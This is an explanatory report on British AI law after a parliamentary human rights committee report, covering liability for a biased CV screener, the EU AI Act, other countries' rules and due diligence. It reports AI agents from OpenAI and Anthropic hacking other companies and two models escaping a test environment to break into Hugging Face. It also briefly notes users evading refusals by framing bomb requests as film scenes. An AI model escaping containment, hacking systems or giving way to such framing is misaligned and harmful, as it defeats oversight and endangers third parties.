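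If the employer were a council, she could also rely on the Human Rights Act and the public sector equality duty. People usually enforce that duty through judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully. Lefley said this was too slow and expensive to be a real safeguard for most people. Although public authorities use AI extensively, she knew of only one case, about police facial recognition.

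#### Her claims against the vendor and the model developer

The applicant has no contract with the vendor, so she would probably have to sue for negligence. She would need to show that the vendor owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused her a foreseeable loss as a result.

The taskforce's statement gives her some hope at first. In its example, the developer of a tool that helps radiologists read scans may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to spot. A vendor that never tested its CV tool for bias seems to be in a rather similar position.

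The two cases differ because the patient suffers a physical injury, whereas the applicant loses the chance of a wage. *Can AI be sued?*, a summary by the law firm Bristows, explains that liability for economic harm generally depends on a "special relationship" in which one party has voluntarily taken on responsibility to the other. The vendor made its promises to the retailer, not the applicant, so her claim would probably fail at the first step.

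The Equality Act offers another possible route, because it forbids people from knowingly helping others to discriminate. But she would have to prove what the vendor knew, for example by obtaining internal tests that showed the disparity. A vendor that had run no tests would be safer from this claim than one that had run them and ignored the results.

A claim against the foundation model's developer would be even harder. According to the taskforce, the developer is unlikely to owe a duty of care over unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of a general-purpose model. Screening CVs is a foreseeable use now, but the developer could argue that the vendor should have tested its own product. The rule on economic loss would be an obstacle here too.

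Product liability would not help either. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products even if they were not careless, but it generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, intends to review how the law treats pure software. Even if the Act covered software, it compensates people for death, personal injury and damage to private property, not the kind of harm the applicant suffered.

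So the only realistic defendant is the retailer, which had the least say in how the tool worked. If it loses, it may struggle to recover the money. The taskforce gives the example of an NHS trust that has to compensate a patient for a fault in a diagnostic tool and then seeks a contribution from its developer. A contribution claim works only against someone who is also liable to the victim. The vendor probably isn't liable to the applicant, in which case the retailer can recover only what its contract allows.

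### How hard is it to prove the cause?

In a negligence claim, a court normally asks whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. If a patient sues over a faulty AI tool that their doctor used, the court has to work out what the tool would have produced if the developer had been careful, and what the doctor would then have done. Lord Murray, a Conservative member of the committee and a barrister, suggested to Hooper that spreading liability along the supply chain could lead to very complex arguments about causation.

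The taskforce thinks the courts can cope. Mills & Reeve, another law firm, describes how an expert can run a system repeatedly with different inputs and compare the results. With a CV tool, this could mean submitting two applications that differ only in the applicant's name. If a company failed to keep records that would have settled the matter, a court can draw inferences against it.

Judges can also relax the usual test. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, notes that the final statement added the option of asking whether someone "materially contributed" to the damage, even if they were not its sole or decisive cause. In *Fairchild* (2002), where science could not establish "but for" causation, the House of Lords accepted that a defendant's material increase in the risk of injury was enough. The courts have not yet applied that exception outside personal injury, so it might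 not help someone who lost a job or a benefit.

These methods seem to make proof manageable for a claimant who has good lawyers, access to the system and a defendant who owes a duty of care. They help much less when the claimant cannot afford an expert or the developer has already replaced the version that caused the harm. The taskforce accepts that the law may need to develop before courts can readily hold providers liable for highly autonomous systems.

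### Is the law sound but under-enforced?

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, the taskforce's statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, is the most serious legal challenge to the committee's view. It concludes that English law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime, according to the Society for Computers and Law's summary, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Whittaker, who was on the expert panel consulted for the statement, takes it as a sign that the common law can adapt without "hasty or prescriptive legislation".

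But the taskforce considered a narrower question than the committee did. It looked at private claims over unintended harm and left out data protection and public authorities' use of AI, so it did not cover prisoner categorisation or benefits reviews. The statement is also an expert opinion, not a ruling. Few AI liability cases have reached the courts, and judges may disagree with it.

The Law Society took a position somewhere between those of the taskforce and Hooper. Cross (2026) reported in *Clearer guidance needed on AI harms* that its chief executive, Ian Jeffery, welcomed the taskforce's work and wanted more clarity about liability for AI harms. Wong told the committee that regulation should rest on principles such as fairness and accountability, with assessments to measure whether organisations meet them. She warned that too much regulation could inhibit innovation, but said that data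 protection law alone does not prevent unethical uses of AI. Hooper was more willing to legislate, and thought the government should introduce its own bill and leave some of the detail to regulators.

Handley Gill instead saw the "practical ability or willingness to enforce" existing law as the immediate challenge, because the government had told regulators to concentrate on growth. It cited the Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition in London, which a member of the public and the director of Big Brother Watch had challenged in court. The Equality and Human Rights Commission joined the case to argue that the force's policy was incompatible with Convention rights, but no regulator had taken public action of its own by September 2025.

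This is a good reason not to expect too much from a new statute, since regulators could neglect that one too. But it does not show that current law is enough, and Handley Gill did not claim it was. The consultancy wanted compulsory transparency for all AI systems, and thought the developer of a medical tool that fails one ethnic group should be liable alongside the hospital or clinic using it.

Enforcement also requires a common standard. Lefley said the 43 territorial police forces of England and Wales could deploy AI in 43 different ways. They had no central testing on police data, and their basic standards of accuracy varied. She called this a "complete wild west", even though the forces are subject to the Human Rights Act, the public sector equality duty and data protection law.

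Better enforcement would still help the rejected applicant a lot. A regulator that required the retailer to produce its pass rates could find the disparity even if she suspected nothing. But enforcement would not give her a right to know about the tool where the law provides none. It also would not require the vendor to test the tool for bias before selling it, or make the vendor or the model developer liable to her for lost wages.

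Other official bodies have found similar gaps. According to Out-Law's *AI adoption linked to risk understanding and regulation*, an earlier government review found that gaps in the law made it difficult to hold AI developers to account and might expose business users to risks they did not fully understand. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee two months after the human rights committee's report, lists inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. It is mainly about the most advanced models, so it covers ordinary screening tools in less detail.

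Some unfair treatment would remain lawful even with perfect enforcement. Suppose the tool had rejected the woman because it could not read the layout of her CV. She would have no discrimination claim unless that was connected to a protected characteristic such as disability. Human recruiters may also reject people for poor reasons, and Parliament has never tried to stop that. The argument for treating software differently is again its scale, since many employers may use the same tool.

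## Is it true that no country regulates AI adequately?

The claim comes from Alex Sobel, chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, who said in his statement announcing the report that nowhere in the world, including the UK, has an approach to AI "that is fit for purpose". The committee is more cautious in the report's summary, where it warns that governments and human rights protections "risk being left behind". Its specific complaints there are about British law. The report has no chapter comparing countries and, according to its contents list, only about two pages on the international nature of the problem. Sobel's statement did not compare countries either, so his claim is best treated as an informed opinion.

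He is probably right if "fit for purpose" means fully meeting the committee's own standard, because none of the best-known AI laws does. But the European Union's AI Act, as written, comes fairly close. Its main weakness in late 2026 is that the rules most relevant to human rights do not yet apply, so nobody knows how well they will work.

### What would count as adequate?

Sobel did not define "fit for purpose", but the rest of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' news release suggests what he meant. He wants protections that cover the whole supply chain and lifecycle, so a law that binds only the deployer would not meet his standard. The committee complains that British regulators cannot test a system before release or block the release of a dangerous one, so an adequate law would let someone do both. Sobel also wants people to know when AI contributes to decisions about them, and to have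 "avenues of redress" if something goes wrong.

Requiring officials to approve every AI system before release would be a high bar. Britain licenses medicines in advance, but most consumer products go on sale without official approval. The committee itself wants prior approval only for high-risk systems, so it would be unfair to call a country's regulation inadequate because it does not inspect low-risk ones such as spam filters. However, even a well-written law does little if it has not taken effect or no one enforces it.

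British law gave the rejected job applicant from the previous section no way to see the screening tool's pass rates before bringing a claim, and no realistic claim against the tool's vendor.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few outright, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, and requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, among other things. It leaves most other uses alone. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models (roughly what the committee calls foundation models), with extra duties for the most powerful. The Act therefore applies to the model developer, the software vendor and the employer in the applicant's case. It does not cover military or national security uses.

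The EU AI Act's design comes from product safety law. Its legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows measures to improve the single market (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must check it against the Act's requirements in a "conformity assessment", much as a manufacturer checks a lift or a toy against safety rules. This approach is better suited to placing duties on companies than to giving rights to individuals.

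In most cases the provider does the checking itself. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses such as hiring, education, credit and policing. Among these, outside assessment bodies have a role only for biometric systems, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A company selling a CV-screening tool will assess its own product and not need anyone's permission to release it. This is well short of the prior approval the committee wants.

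#### The timetable and the delay

The Act became law on 1 August 2024, but its rules start in stages. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these dates:

- **2 February 2025:** the first bans.
- **2 August 2025:** duties on providers of general-purpose models.
- **2 August 2026:** transparency rules, and the start of enforcement for the rules then in force.
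- **2 December 2026:** bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material.
- **2 December 2027:** rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III.
- **2 August 2028:** rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

The last two dates were set in July 2026, when the EU postponed the Annex III rules by 16 months and the product rules by a year in an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The EU blamed late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Without standards, a vendor may know that it has to control bias but not which tests would satisfy the authorities. That is a reasonable argument for delay, but the delay leaves people without the protection for longer. The European Commission first proposed the Act in April 2021, more than six and a half years before the hiring rules will apply.

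Some systems will be exempt for even longer. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A vendor that launches a biased CV tool in November 2027 could still sell it to private employers in 2029. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. The exemption may not last long in practice because software companies tend to update their products often, but it gives them a reason not to change an old design.

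The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they only have to support staff in learning about it. The Omnibus strengthened the Act in other ways. It added the deepfake ban and allowed more companies to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias, under strict conditions. This makes disparities between ethnic groups easier to find, although the companies are not required to look for them.

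#### Enforcement so far

The European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and exercises them through its AI Office. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, the Commission can demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them and require a provider to reduce risks. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million.

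Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. This is close to the power that the committee says British regulators lack, but it isn't a licensing system, because the Commission has to decide to investigate and developers don't have to wait for its approval.

Few people are available to do this work. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Detailed European Union rules cover how outside experts may carry out evaluations for it.

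The AI Office still started quickly, sending its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, the rules faced what Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described as their first test. According to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies, but lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered such incidents.

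One reason for doubt is that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. Two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the exemption covers such cases, the EU's most advanced law has a gap at the stage where the committee wants regulators to be able to act. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

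His complaint appears in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai that also describes slow progress in the member states. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact for enforcement, though the deadline was August 2025. The delay matters because national authorities will supervise most ordinary high-risk systems.

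The EU's record with an earlier law suggests that penalties may take years. Its Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest online platforms in August 2023. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes how the Commission opened cases against X and other companies but imposed no fines in the first year. The first fine, €120 million against X, came in December 2025. The Commission has also used the Act against AI harms, opening an investigation into X in January 2026 over sexualised images made with the Grok chatbot, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

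#### What could the rejected applicant do?

If she lived in France and applied after the hiring rules took effect, she would be better protected than in Britain. The vendor would have had to examine its data for bias before selling the tool. She could ask the retailer to explain what part the tool played in its decision, and complain to the national authority, which could investigate both the vendor and the retailer.

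The vendor would also benefit. 高 describes a separate complaints route for companies that build on someone else's model, the "squeezed middle" of the supply chain. They can use it if, for example, the developer's technical documentation falls short.

But the Act does not give the applicant compensation. Any fine would go into public funds, and she would still need to sue under ordinary discrimination law. The Commission proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, then withdrew it in 2025. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, cover software, but they only compensate people for injuries, damaged property and lost data, so they would not help someone who missed out on a job.

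### South Korea, China and the United States

| Regime | Whom it covers | Checks before release | Redress for individuals | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model developers, system providers and deployers | Mostly by the provider | Explanations and complaints, but no compensation | Model rules in force; high-risk rules due in 2027 and 2028 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers and firms offering AI products or services | Mostly by the provider | A limited right to an explanation | In force, with a grace period on fines |
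| China's AI rules | Mainly services offered to the public | By the state, for many public services | Complaints, and some rights over automated decisions | In force |
| US state laws | Varies by state | Rarely required | Varies; strongest in employment | A patchwork |
| US federal commitments | Large developers that sign up | Voluntary | None | Voluntary |

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's law, it has stricter rules for certain "high-impact" uses, including hiring. For these uses, companies must manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. But an organisation that only uses someone else's AI in its own work generally counts as a "user" and has few duties, so the retailer might have none. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about £15,000), and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. The Act has no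 list of banned uses. It covers developers better than British law does, but its penalties would do little to deter a large company.

China regulates AI through separate measures on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI content, rather than a single law. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it launches a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Of these regimes, China's probably gives the authorities the most control over AI before its release.

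However, that control serves a different purpose. The generative AI rules forbid discrimination, but they also require content to uphold "core socialist values" and not to undermine the state. They do not apply to tools that a company uses only internally, so they probably do not cover the CV screener. China's personal information law would let the applicant ask for an explanation of an automated decision with a major effect on her. But the Communist Party oversees the regulators and the courts, so people have little protection against the state's use of AI. A human rights committee could hardly call China's system fit for purpose, even though it passes one of the tests more clearly than the EU does.

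In the United States, protection depends heavily on where someone lives. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. This helps the authorities watch for catastrophic risks but would not help the applicant. Illinois instead protects people applying for jobs. Since the same month, it has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in recruitment and required them to give notice when they use AI for this purpose.

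New York City does more to provide the evidence she needs. Employers there must get an independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools, and they must publish a summary that includes selection rates by race. Such an audit would probably have revealed the tool's lower pass rate for Black applicants. But the rule covers only tools that substantially help or replace human judgement, so an employer can argue that its recruiters made the real decision.

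These laws are also vulnerable to delay and federal challenge. In 2024 Colorado passed a broader law for developers and deployers of high-risk systems, then postponed it before it took effect. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary commitments from large developers. These can lead to useful testing, but a rejected job applicant cannot enforce them. She could still use federal discrimination law, which covers employers who use AI, but she would face many of the same problems of proof as in Britain.

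### The Framework Convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention binds states rather than companies. It requires states to make sure that activities throughout the AI lifecycle are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but gives them a lot of freedom in how they do so. Its principles include transparency, accountability, equality and privacy.

Some of the convention's duties are more specific. When an AI system could significantly affect people's human rights, states must ensure that relevant records are kept, and that those affected can get enough information to contest a decision and have an effective way to complain to the authorities. States must also have a system for assessing and reducing risks, consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, and have independent oversight. These duties resemble the committee's proposals, although the convention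 does not require a single AI regulator or prior approval.

#### Private companies and national security

The convention is weaker on private companies than on public bodies. It applies in full to public authorities and to private firms acting for them. For all other firms, a state can either apply the same obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. A government could argue that its existing equality and data protection laws are such measures. If the UK did so, ratification might change very little for someone turned down by a private retailer.

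States do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, though these must still respect international human rights law. The convention does not cover national defence. Ordinary policing, prisons and the benefits system have no general exemption, so the convention would cover most of the public-sector uses of AI that worry the committee.

#### Signature, ratification and British law

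The UK signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, as did the United States, Israel and the EU. Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025. A state that signs signals that it intends to join, but it has to ratify the treaty to be bound by it. The convention comes into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The UK had not ratified it when the committee reported.

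Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who also advises a law firm on AI policy, asked ministers in a debate when the government would ratify the convention and how it would carry it out, saying it would set "binding duties on the UK" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026). He asked again on 23 June 2026, reminding ministers of their statement that "existing laws and measures will be enhanced" once the UK ratified (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). That statement suggests British law does not already do everything the treaty requires.

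Ratification alone would not give anyone new rights in a British court, because a treaty does not change domestic law until Parliament legislates. The convention also has no court to hear individual complaints. Instead, states report their progress to a conference of the parties. The committee's call for the AI Bill to give the convention "full effect" therefore matters more than ratification. *Innovation thrives when rights come first*, by the ECNL, a European non-profit that works on civil society law, also asked for prompt ratification and a flexible law covering all sectors.

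The meaning of "full effect" would depend on how the Bill treated private firms. If it applied the convention's obligations to them directly, the retailer and the vendor would have to keep records and give the applicant enough information to challenge her rejection. This would partly fill the gap left by the Human Rights Act. If the Bill relied on other measures, it would mainly affect councils, police forces and government departments. The committee wants to put duties on the whole supply chain, which suggests that it wants the obligations to apply to firms directly.

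### Why start from a law that is not good enough?

The committee can consistently call every country's approach inadequate and still recommend borrowing from the EU Act. Rijo quotes the report as saying only that the Act "may provide a useful point of departure" for deciding the scope of due diligence, with provisions tailored to the UK. The committee can admire how the Act divides duties between developers and deployers while thinking that it has weak checks before release and offers too little redress.

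The EU's delays are a more serious problem for the committee. Its members want broad principles in the Bill and the detail in codes of practice, which are quicker to update than an Act of Parliament. The EU also left much of the detail until later, and postponed its high-risk rules because the standards were not ready. A British regulator could face similar delays if firms' duties depended on codes it had not yet written. Parliament could reduce the risk by making the basic duties enforceable without the codes, though this would create more uncertainty for companies.

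If Sobel is right that no country has an approach that works, the committee also cannot point to one as proof that its own would. Ministers could reasonably say they would rather see how the EU's high-risk rules perform first. But those rules will not start until December 2027, and any results will take longer. Waiting would leave British applicants without protection in the meantime.

There is also a practical argument for staying close to the EU's rules. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that technology companies at the committee's last hearing said they would welcome more consistent standards across countries. The AI Act already applies to foreign firms that supply AI systems to the EU market. From December 2027, a British vendor launching a new CV tool in Paris and Leeds will have to check it for bias before selling it in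 Paris, but current British law does not require the same check for Leeds.

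## What would developers and deployers have to do?

Under the committee's proposals, that vendor would have to check its tool for British customers too, and would probably need official permission before selling it. The AI Bill would sort AI systems by the risk they pose to human rights. Everyone in the supply chain of a high-risk system would have a duty of due diligence, which would require them to look for possible harm, act to prevent it and respond if it happened anyway. High-risk systems would also need approval before anyone supplied or used them.

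Due diligence is the better understood of these two duties because companies in other industries have practised it for about fifteen years. Prior approval is more ambitious, and the committee has not specified most of the details that would determine whether it works.

### Sorting systems by risk

Rijo quotes the committee as asking for "proportionately more demanding obligations for higher-risk AI systems and AI models". Low-risk uses would have lighter rules. The committee's examples are planning social events, shopping and simple administrative tasks. The most dangerous uses would be illegal.

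A system's tier would depend on its use as well as its technology. The same language model can suggest games for a birthday party and rank candidates for a job. Even the committee's low-risk examples could move to a higher tier. A shopping assistant that recommends trainers poses little risk, but one that decides which customers can pay in instalments affects their access to credit, and the EU AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk.

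The number of people affected could matter too. Handley Gill wanted higher standards for any use of AI that is high-risk or could have a large-scale impact, and closer oversight of general-purpose systems because so many products depend on them. The committee's wording covers models as well as systems, so a foundation model might have its own tier before anyone has built a product on it.

#### Who would decide what is high-risk?

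Neither the committee's news release nor the recommendations Rijo quotes include a list of high-risk uses or specify who would write one. Parliament could put a list in the Act, a minister or regulator could maintain one, or companies could classify their own systems using general criteria.

The EU mixes these methods. Lawmakers wrote the list in Annex III of its Act, and the European Commission can amend it. A provider whose system is on the list may decide that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task, but must document its reasons. It cannot do this if the system profiles people, so a tool that ranks job applicants stays high-risk. Letting companies classify their own products keeps up with new technology better than a fixed list, but it gives the decision to the firm that would have to pay to meet the stricter rules.

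The cost of the scheme would depend largely on how long the list is. In 2021, the European Commission estimated that no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Kutterer (2024) explains that the Commission was responding to critics who feared overregulation, and that foundation models have since changed the risks.

Louise Hooper, a Garden Court barrister, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that a risk-based approach means "regulating backwards", because the law covers a use only once it is known to be risky. She thought a rights-based approach might work better. The committee's scheme partly does this by making risk to human rights the test. That test could cover a new use from its first day, but only if someone were responsible for applying it.

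#### Principles and codes

The committee wants the Act to set out broad principles and codes of practice to provide the detail. Ellen Lefley of JUSTICE recommended a similar approach for AI in policing, modelled on the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which sets out the main principles and leaves matters such as how officers conduct interviews to codes. She worried that codes would get less democratic scrutiny than an Act, and suggested a permanent citizens' panel or assembly to make up for this.

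The AI Bill would also have to specify what happens to a company that ignores a code. A police officer who breaches one of the 1984 Act's codes does not in itself commit an offence, but a court can take the breach into account. If the AI codes had the same limited force, a company could argue that it had met the broad principle in its own way. This flexibility would be useful, but it would make violations harder to prove.

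### Who is best able to prevent harm?

The committee's principle is that responsibility for preventing harm "should sit with those who are best able to do so". The legal scholar Guido Calabresi similarly argued that the law should put the cost of accidents on whoever could have avoided them most cheaply. With AI, the ability to prevent harm is often split between firms. Only the developer of a foundation model can change its training data. The vendor of a recruitment tool decides what its scores measure, and the employer knows what the job involves and sees who applies.

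Microsoft's Ginny Badanes told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that "responsibility follows meaningful control". This is similar to the committee's principle, but the two could lead to different results when a developer gives up control. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so its developer may be unable to monitor it or switch it off. If responsibility depended on current control, the developer's share would shrink on release. Under the committee's principle, the developer should still be responsible for any checks it was best able to make before release.

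Rob Sherman of Meta defended open models at the same hearing. He called them a "glass box" because anyone can examine them, and said Meta also shared software to help deployers add protections. This is useful to a vendor with skilled engineers, but most employers could do little with it.

### What does due diligence involve?

The best-known standard is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They expect every company to respect human rights, whatever its size or industry, and to carry out due diligence in four steps:

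1. Identify the harms that the company may cause, contribute to or be linked to through its suppliers and customers, and consult the people who could be affected.
2. Act on the findings, for example by changing a product or putting pressure on a supplier.
3. Track whether those actions worked.
4. Report publicly on what it has done.

A company that has caused or contributed to harm should also help put it right. Because risks change, companies have to repeat the steps for as long as they supply or use the product.

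If a company cannot address every harm at once, it should start with the most severe. Severity depends on how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to reverse. Suppose a company makes a music app that gives bad recommendations to a million people and a benefits tool that wrongly stops payments to 500 families. It should fix the benefits tool first, because some of the families could lose their homes, and repaying the money later would not undo that.

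The Guiding Principles are not legally binding. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Submission to the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights Inquiry* (2025) describes them as part of a well-established foundation for AI rules and calls for due diligence across the AI lifecycle. The Initiative's members include leading technology companies, so at least part of the industry accepts the idea. But voluntary principles have not made due diligence normal practice, even for governments. Sanchez-Graells's *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement* says a UN working group found that states were largely buying and using AI without adequate safeguards such as human rights impact assessments.

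Microsoft has tried the first step. Badanes said that an independent assessment had identified the company's five most important human rights risks from AI: bias and hallucinations (false outputs), misuse and unsafe deployment, working conditions in the supply chain, environmental damage, and unequal access to AI. This list may help a large company set priorities, but it is too general to show whether a particular hiring or benefits tool is safe.

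#### The Council of Europe's method

HUDERIA, which the Council of Europe adopted in November 2024, is better suited to examining a single system. It is a voluntary method for assessing how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and can help states apply the Framework Convention. David Leslie, who appeared at the committee's first hearing, led early work on HUDERIA at the Alan Turing Institute.

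The assessors first look at the system's purpose, design and setting to identify the risks and decide how much more work to do. They then consult people the system could affect, judge how likely and severe each harm would be, and write a plan for reducing the risks. They revisit the assessment when the system or its setting changes.

Mary-Ann Stephenson, chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that HM Revenue and Customs had used AI to look for people who were still claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, the claimants had not left permanently. Some might have flown out and come home over the Irish land border, and others had never taken their flight. If officials had consulted families in Northern Ireland or checked a small sample by hand, they would probably have found these problems before any parent received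 a letter.

#### How much care is enough?

Due diligence usually requires a firm to take proper steps, but not to guarantee that nobody will be harmed. The Joint Committee on Human Rights says firms should do whatever is necessary to prevent "an unacceptable risk to human rights", but does not say how much risk is acceptable. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. That duty could be stricter, depending on its wording, because a developer might be liable even if it had been careful.

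Handley Gill suggested considering minimum standards, with protection from liability for companies that meet them. This would give firms a strong reason to comply. But if a standard were weak, someone harmed by a system that met it might have no claim against the developer, which is one of the problems the committee wants to solve.

### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act shows how lawmakers can turn due diligence into specific duties. The European Commission gives the example of a CV-screening tool. The company that develops it is the "provider", and a company that uses it, such as a bank, is the "deployer". The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, check its data, write instructions and design the system so that people can oversee it. *Chapter III*, a guide to this part of the Act, describes the resulting evidence file, which includes a risk management record and documents about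 data. The provider must also keep its technical documentation for ten years, monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents.

A deployer has less to do. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, watch for problems and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. An employer must also tell its workers before using a high-risk system on them.

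Hooper thought that the EU Act was reasonably good at dividing responsibility in this way. Under the Act, a company becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or adapts a general system for a high-risk purpose. This applies even if someone else trained the model.

The EU Act requires public bodies, private firms providing public services, and companies using AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance to assess how their use of a system will affect people's rights. Most private employers don't have to. A bank, for example, would have to do an assessment before scoring borrowers but not before screening job applicants. The UK committee wants due diligence from everyone in the chain, so an employer might have to do more in the UK than in the EU.

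### An example: recruitment software

The committee has not set out each firm's duties in detail. The table shows what those duties might be for a recruitment tool, based on the UN's steps and the EU's rules.

| Firm | Before release or use | Afterwards | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model developer | Test for known risks, including bias; review the training data; tell customers which uses it has not tested | Investigate customers' reports; warn them about faults and changes | Data sources, test results, known limits, differences between versions |
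| Recruitment software vendor | Check that scores reflect ability to do the job; compare results between groups; consult jobseekers; apply for approval | Repeat the tests after changes; report serious failures | Design choices, risk assessment, test results, fixes, complaints |
| Employer | Examine the vendor's evidence; try the tool on past applications; choose who can overrule it | Monitor pass rates; stop using the tool if it seems unfair; tell the vendor | Reasons for choosing the tool, results by group, overruled decisions, complaints |

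The vendor could start by putting the same 1,000 CVs through the tool twice, changing only the names. If 300 pass with typically white British names and 240 pass with typically Nigerian ones, the names alone have reduced candidates' chances by a fifth. The vendor could hide names from the tool, but schools or addresses might still act as proxies for ethnicity. It would then have to check whether those details help predict who will do the job well.

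The employer cannot rely entirely on these results, because its applicants and jobs may differ from the vendor's test cases. However, a small employer may have too few applicants to find a pattern. If five Black people apply to a café, one more rejection lowers their pass rate by 20 percentage points. It would make more sense for the café to send its figures to the vendor, which would pool the results from all its customers. This is a good reason to vary duties by role, as the committee proposes. A small firm's main duty might then be to choose a properly tested product.

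The vendor would need information from the foundation model's developer, which might refuse on grounds of commercial secrecy. Hooper urged the committee not to be "hoodwinked" by this argument, since the Information Commissioner's Office and the commercial courts already handle confidential material. The EU has had similar trouble. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, reported that European Parliament officials had provisionally agreed to make general-purpose model providers cooperate with downstream firms, with penalties for refusing.

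If these records had existed, the rejected applicant's lawyers would have known exactly which documents to ask for.

### Can a developer foresee how people will use a general model?

James Drayson of Locai Labs told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that "we do not yet know what all the risks will be" from general models. Iulian Serban of LawZero compared fixing the models to patching an infinite roof with duct tape. When developers teach a model to refuse a request for bomb-making instructions, users get the same instructions by asking for them in a film scene. When developers fix that, users find another workaround.

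This is a good argument against expecting a developer to list every possible harm, but a weaker one against requiring due diligence. A developer can test for well-known problems, tell customers what it has not tested, and act quickly on new reports. A vendor that turns the model into a recruitment tool knows what the tool is for and can assess it properly. Drayson himself thought developers of foundation models should have specific duties to avoid risks to human rights, and the committee's chair noted that all three witnesses agreed. Locai had already decided not to offer its chatbot to under-18s, although no rule required it to.

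But it will still be unclear which firm is responsible for some problems. A vendor may find that its tool is biased but be unable to tell whether the foundation model is the cause. The developer may not know either if it has tested the model only for general faults. The law would have to require them to investigate together, or at least specify which firm must investigate first.

### Would the assessments become paperwork?

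Companies can produce long risk assessments without making anything safer. *The European Union's AI Act*, by the legal scholars Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung, argues that the EU leaves critical tasks largely to AI providers without adequate oversight. Yeung was the committee's special adviser, so its members had good access to this criticism when they chose the EU Act as a starting point.

Serban told the committee that a leading engineer at a major AI company had warned that a new model was failing its tests and had "huge problems", but his boss had told him to release it anyway. The story is second-hand and the company is unnamed, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. It does show that a company can run internal tests, record the results and still ignore them.

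Kay Firth-Butterfield, the consultant who appeared with him, suggested that companies could publish declarations about responsible AI, similar to the statements they publish under the Modern Slavery Act. That Act is a poor model. The version Parliament passed in 2015 required large companies to publish a yearly statement about slavery in their supply chains, but they could comply by stating that they had taken no steps.

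Serban proposed having independent auditors examine a company's models, training data and internal processes. Baroness Kennedy doubted that enough people had the necessary expertise, but Serban was certain there were enough to start with the large companies. Auditors also need the right data. Hooper pointed out that the EU's permission to use sensitive data for bias tests did not extend to equality bodies.

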